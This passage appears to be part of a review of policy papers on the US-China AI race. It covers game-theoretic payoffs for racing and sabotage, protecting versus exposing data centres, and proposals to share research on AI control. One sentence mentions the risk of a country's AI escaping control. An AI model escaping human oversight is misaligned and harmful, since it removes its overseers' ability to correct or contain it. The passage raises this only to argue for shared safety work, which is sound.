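The paper does argue firmly against racing. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma and lowers the payoffs to allow for accidents and for the chance that the winner gains no decisive lead. Each side then gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing is no longer always better than holding back, but it is never worse, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Sabotage could change that by cutting the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2. Each side would then do better to hold back if it thought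 the other was more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Mazarr would rather make sabotage pointless. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, to watch each other closely, to keep up in research, and to hide, spread out and protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over any attempt to slow AI development.

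Both camps draw on the Cold War, when each superpower's cities were exposed to attack but many of its missiles were protected. Hendrycks and his colleagues would leave data centres exposed, like the cities, so that neither side would dare to attack. Mazarr would protect them, like the missiles, so that nobody gained by striking first. His approach is safer if AI advances gradually. But if one country could suddenly leap to dominance, protected data centres would leave its rivals with no mild way to stop it.

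Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of such a race could persuade it to try. They recommend that governments share research on keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival's AI escapes. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.
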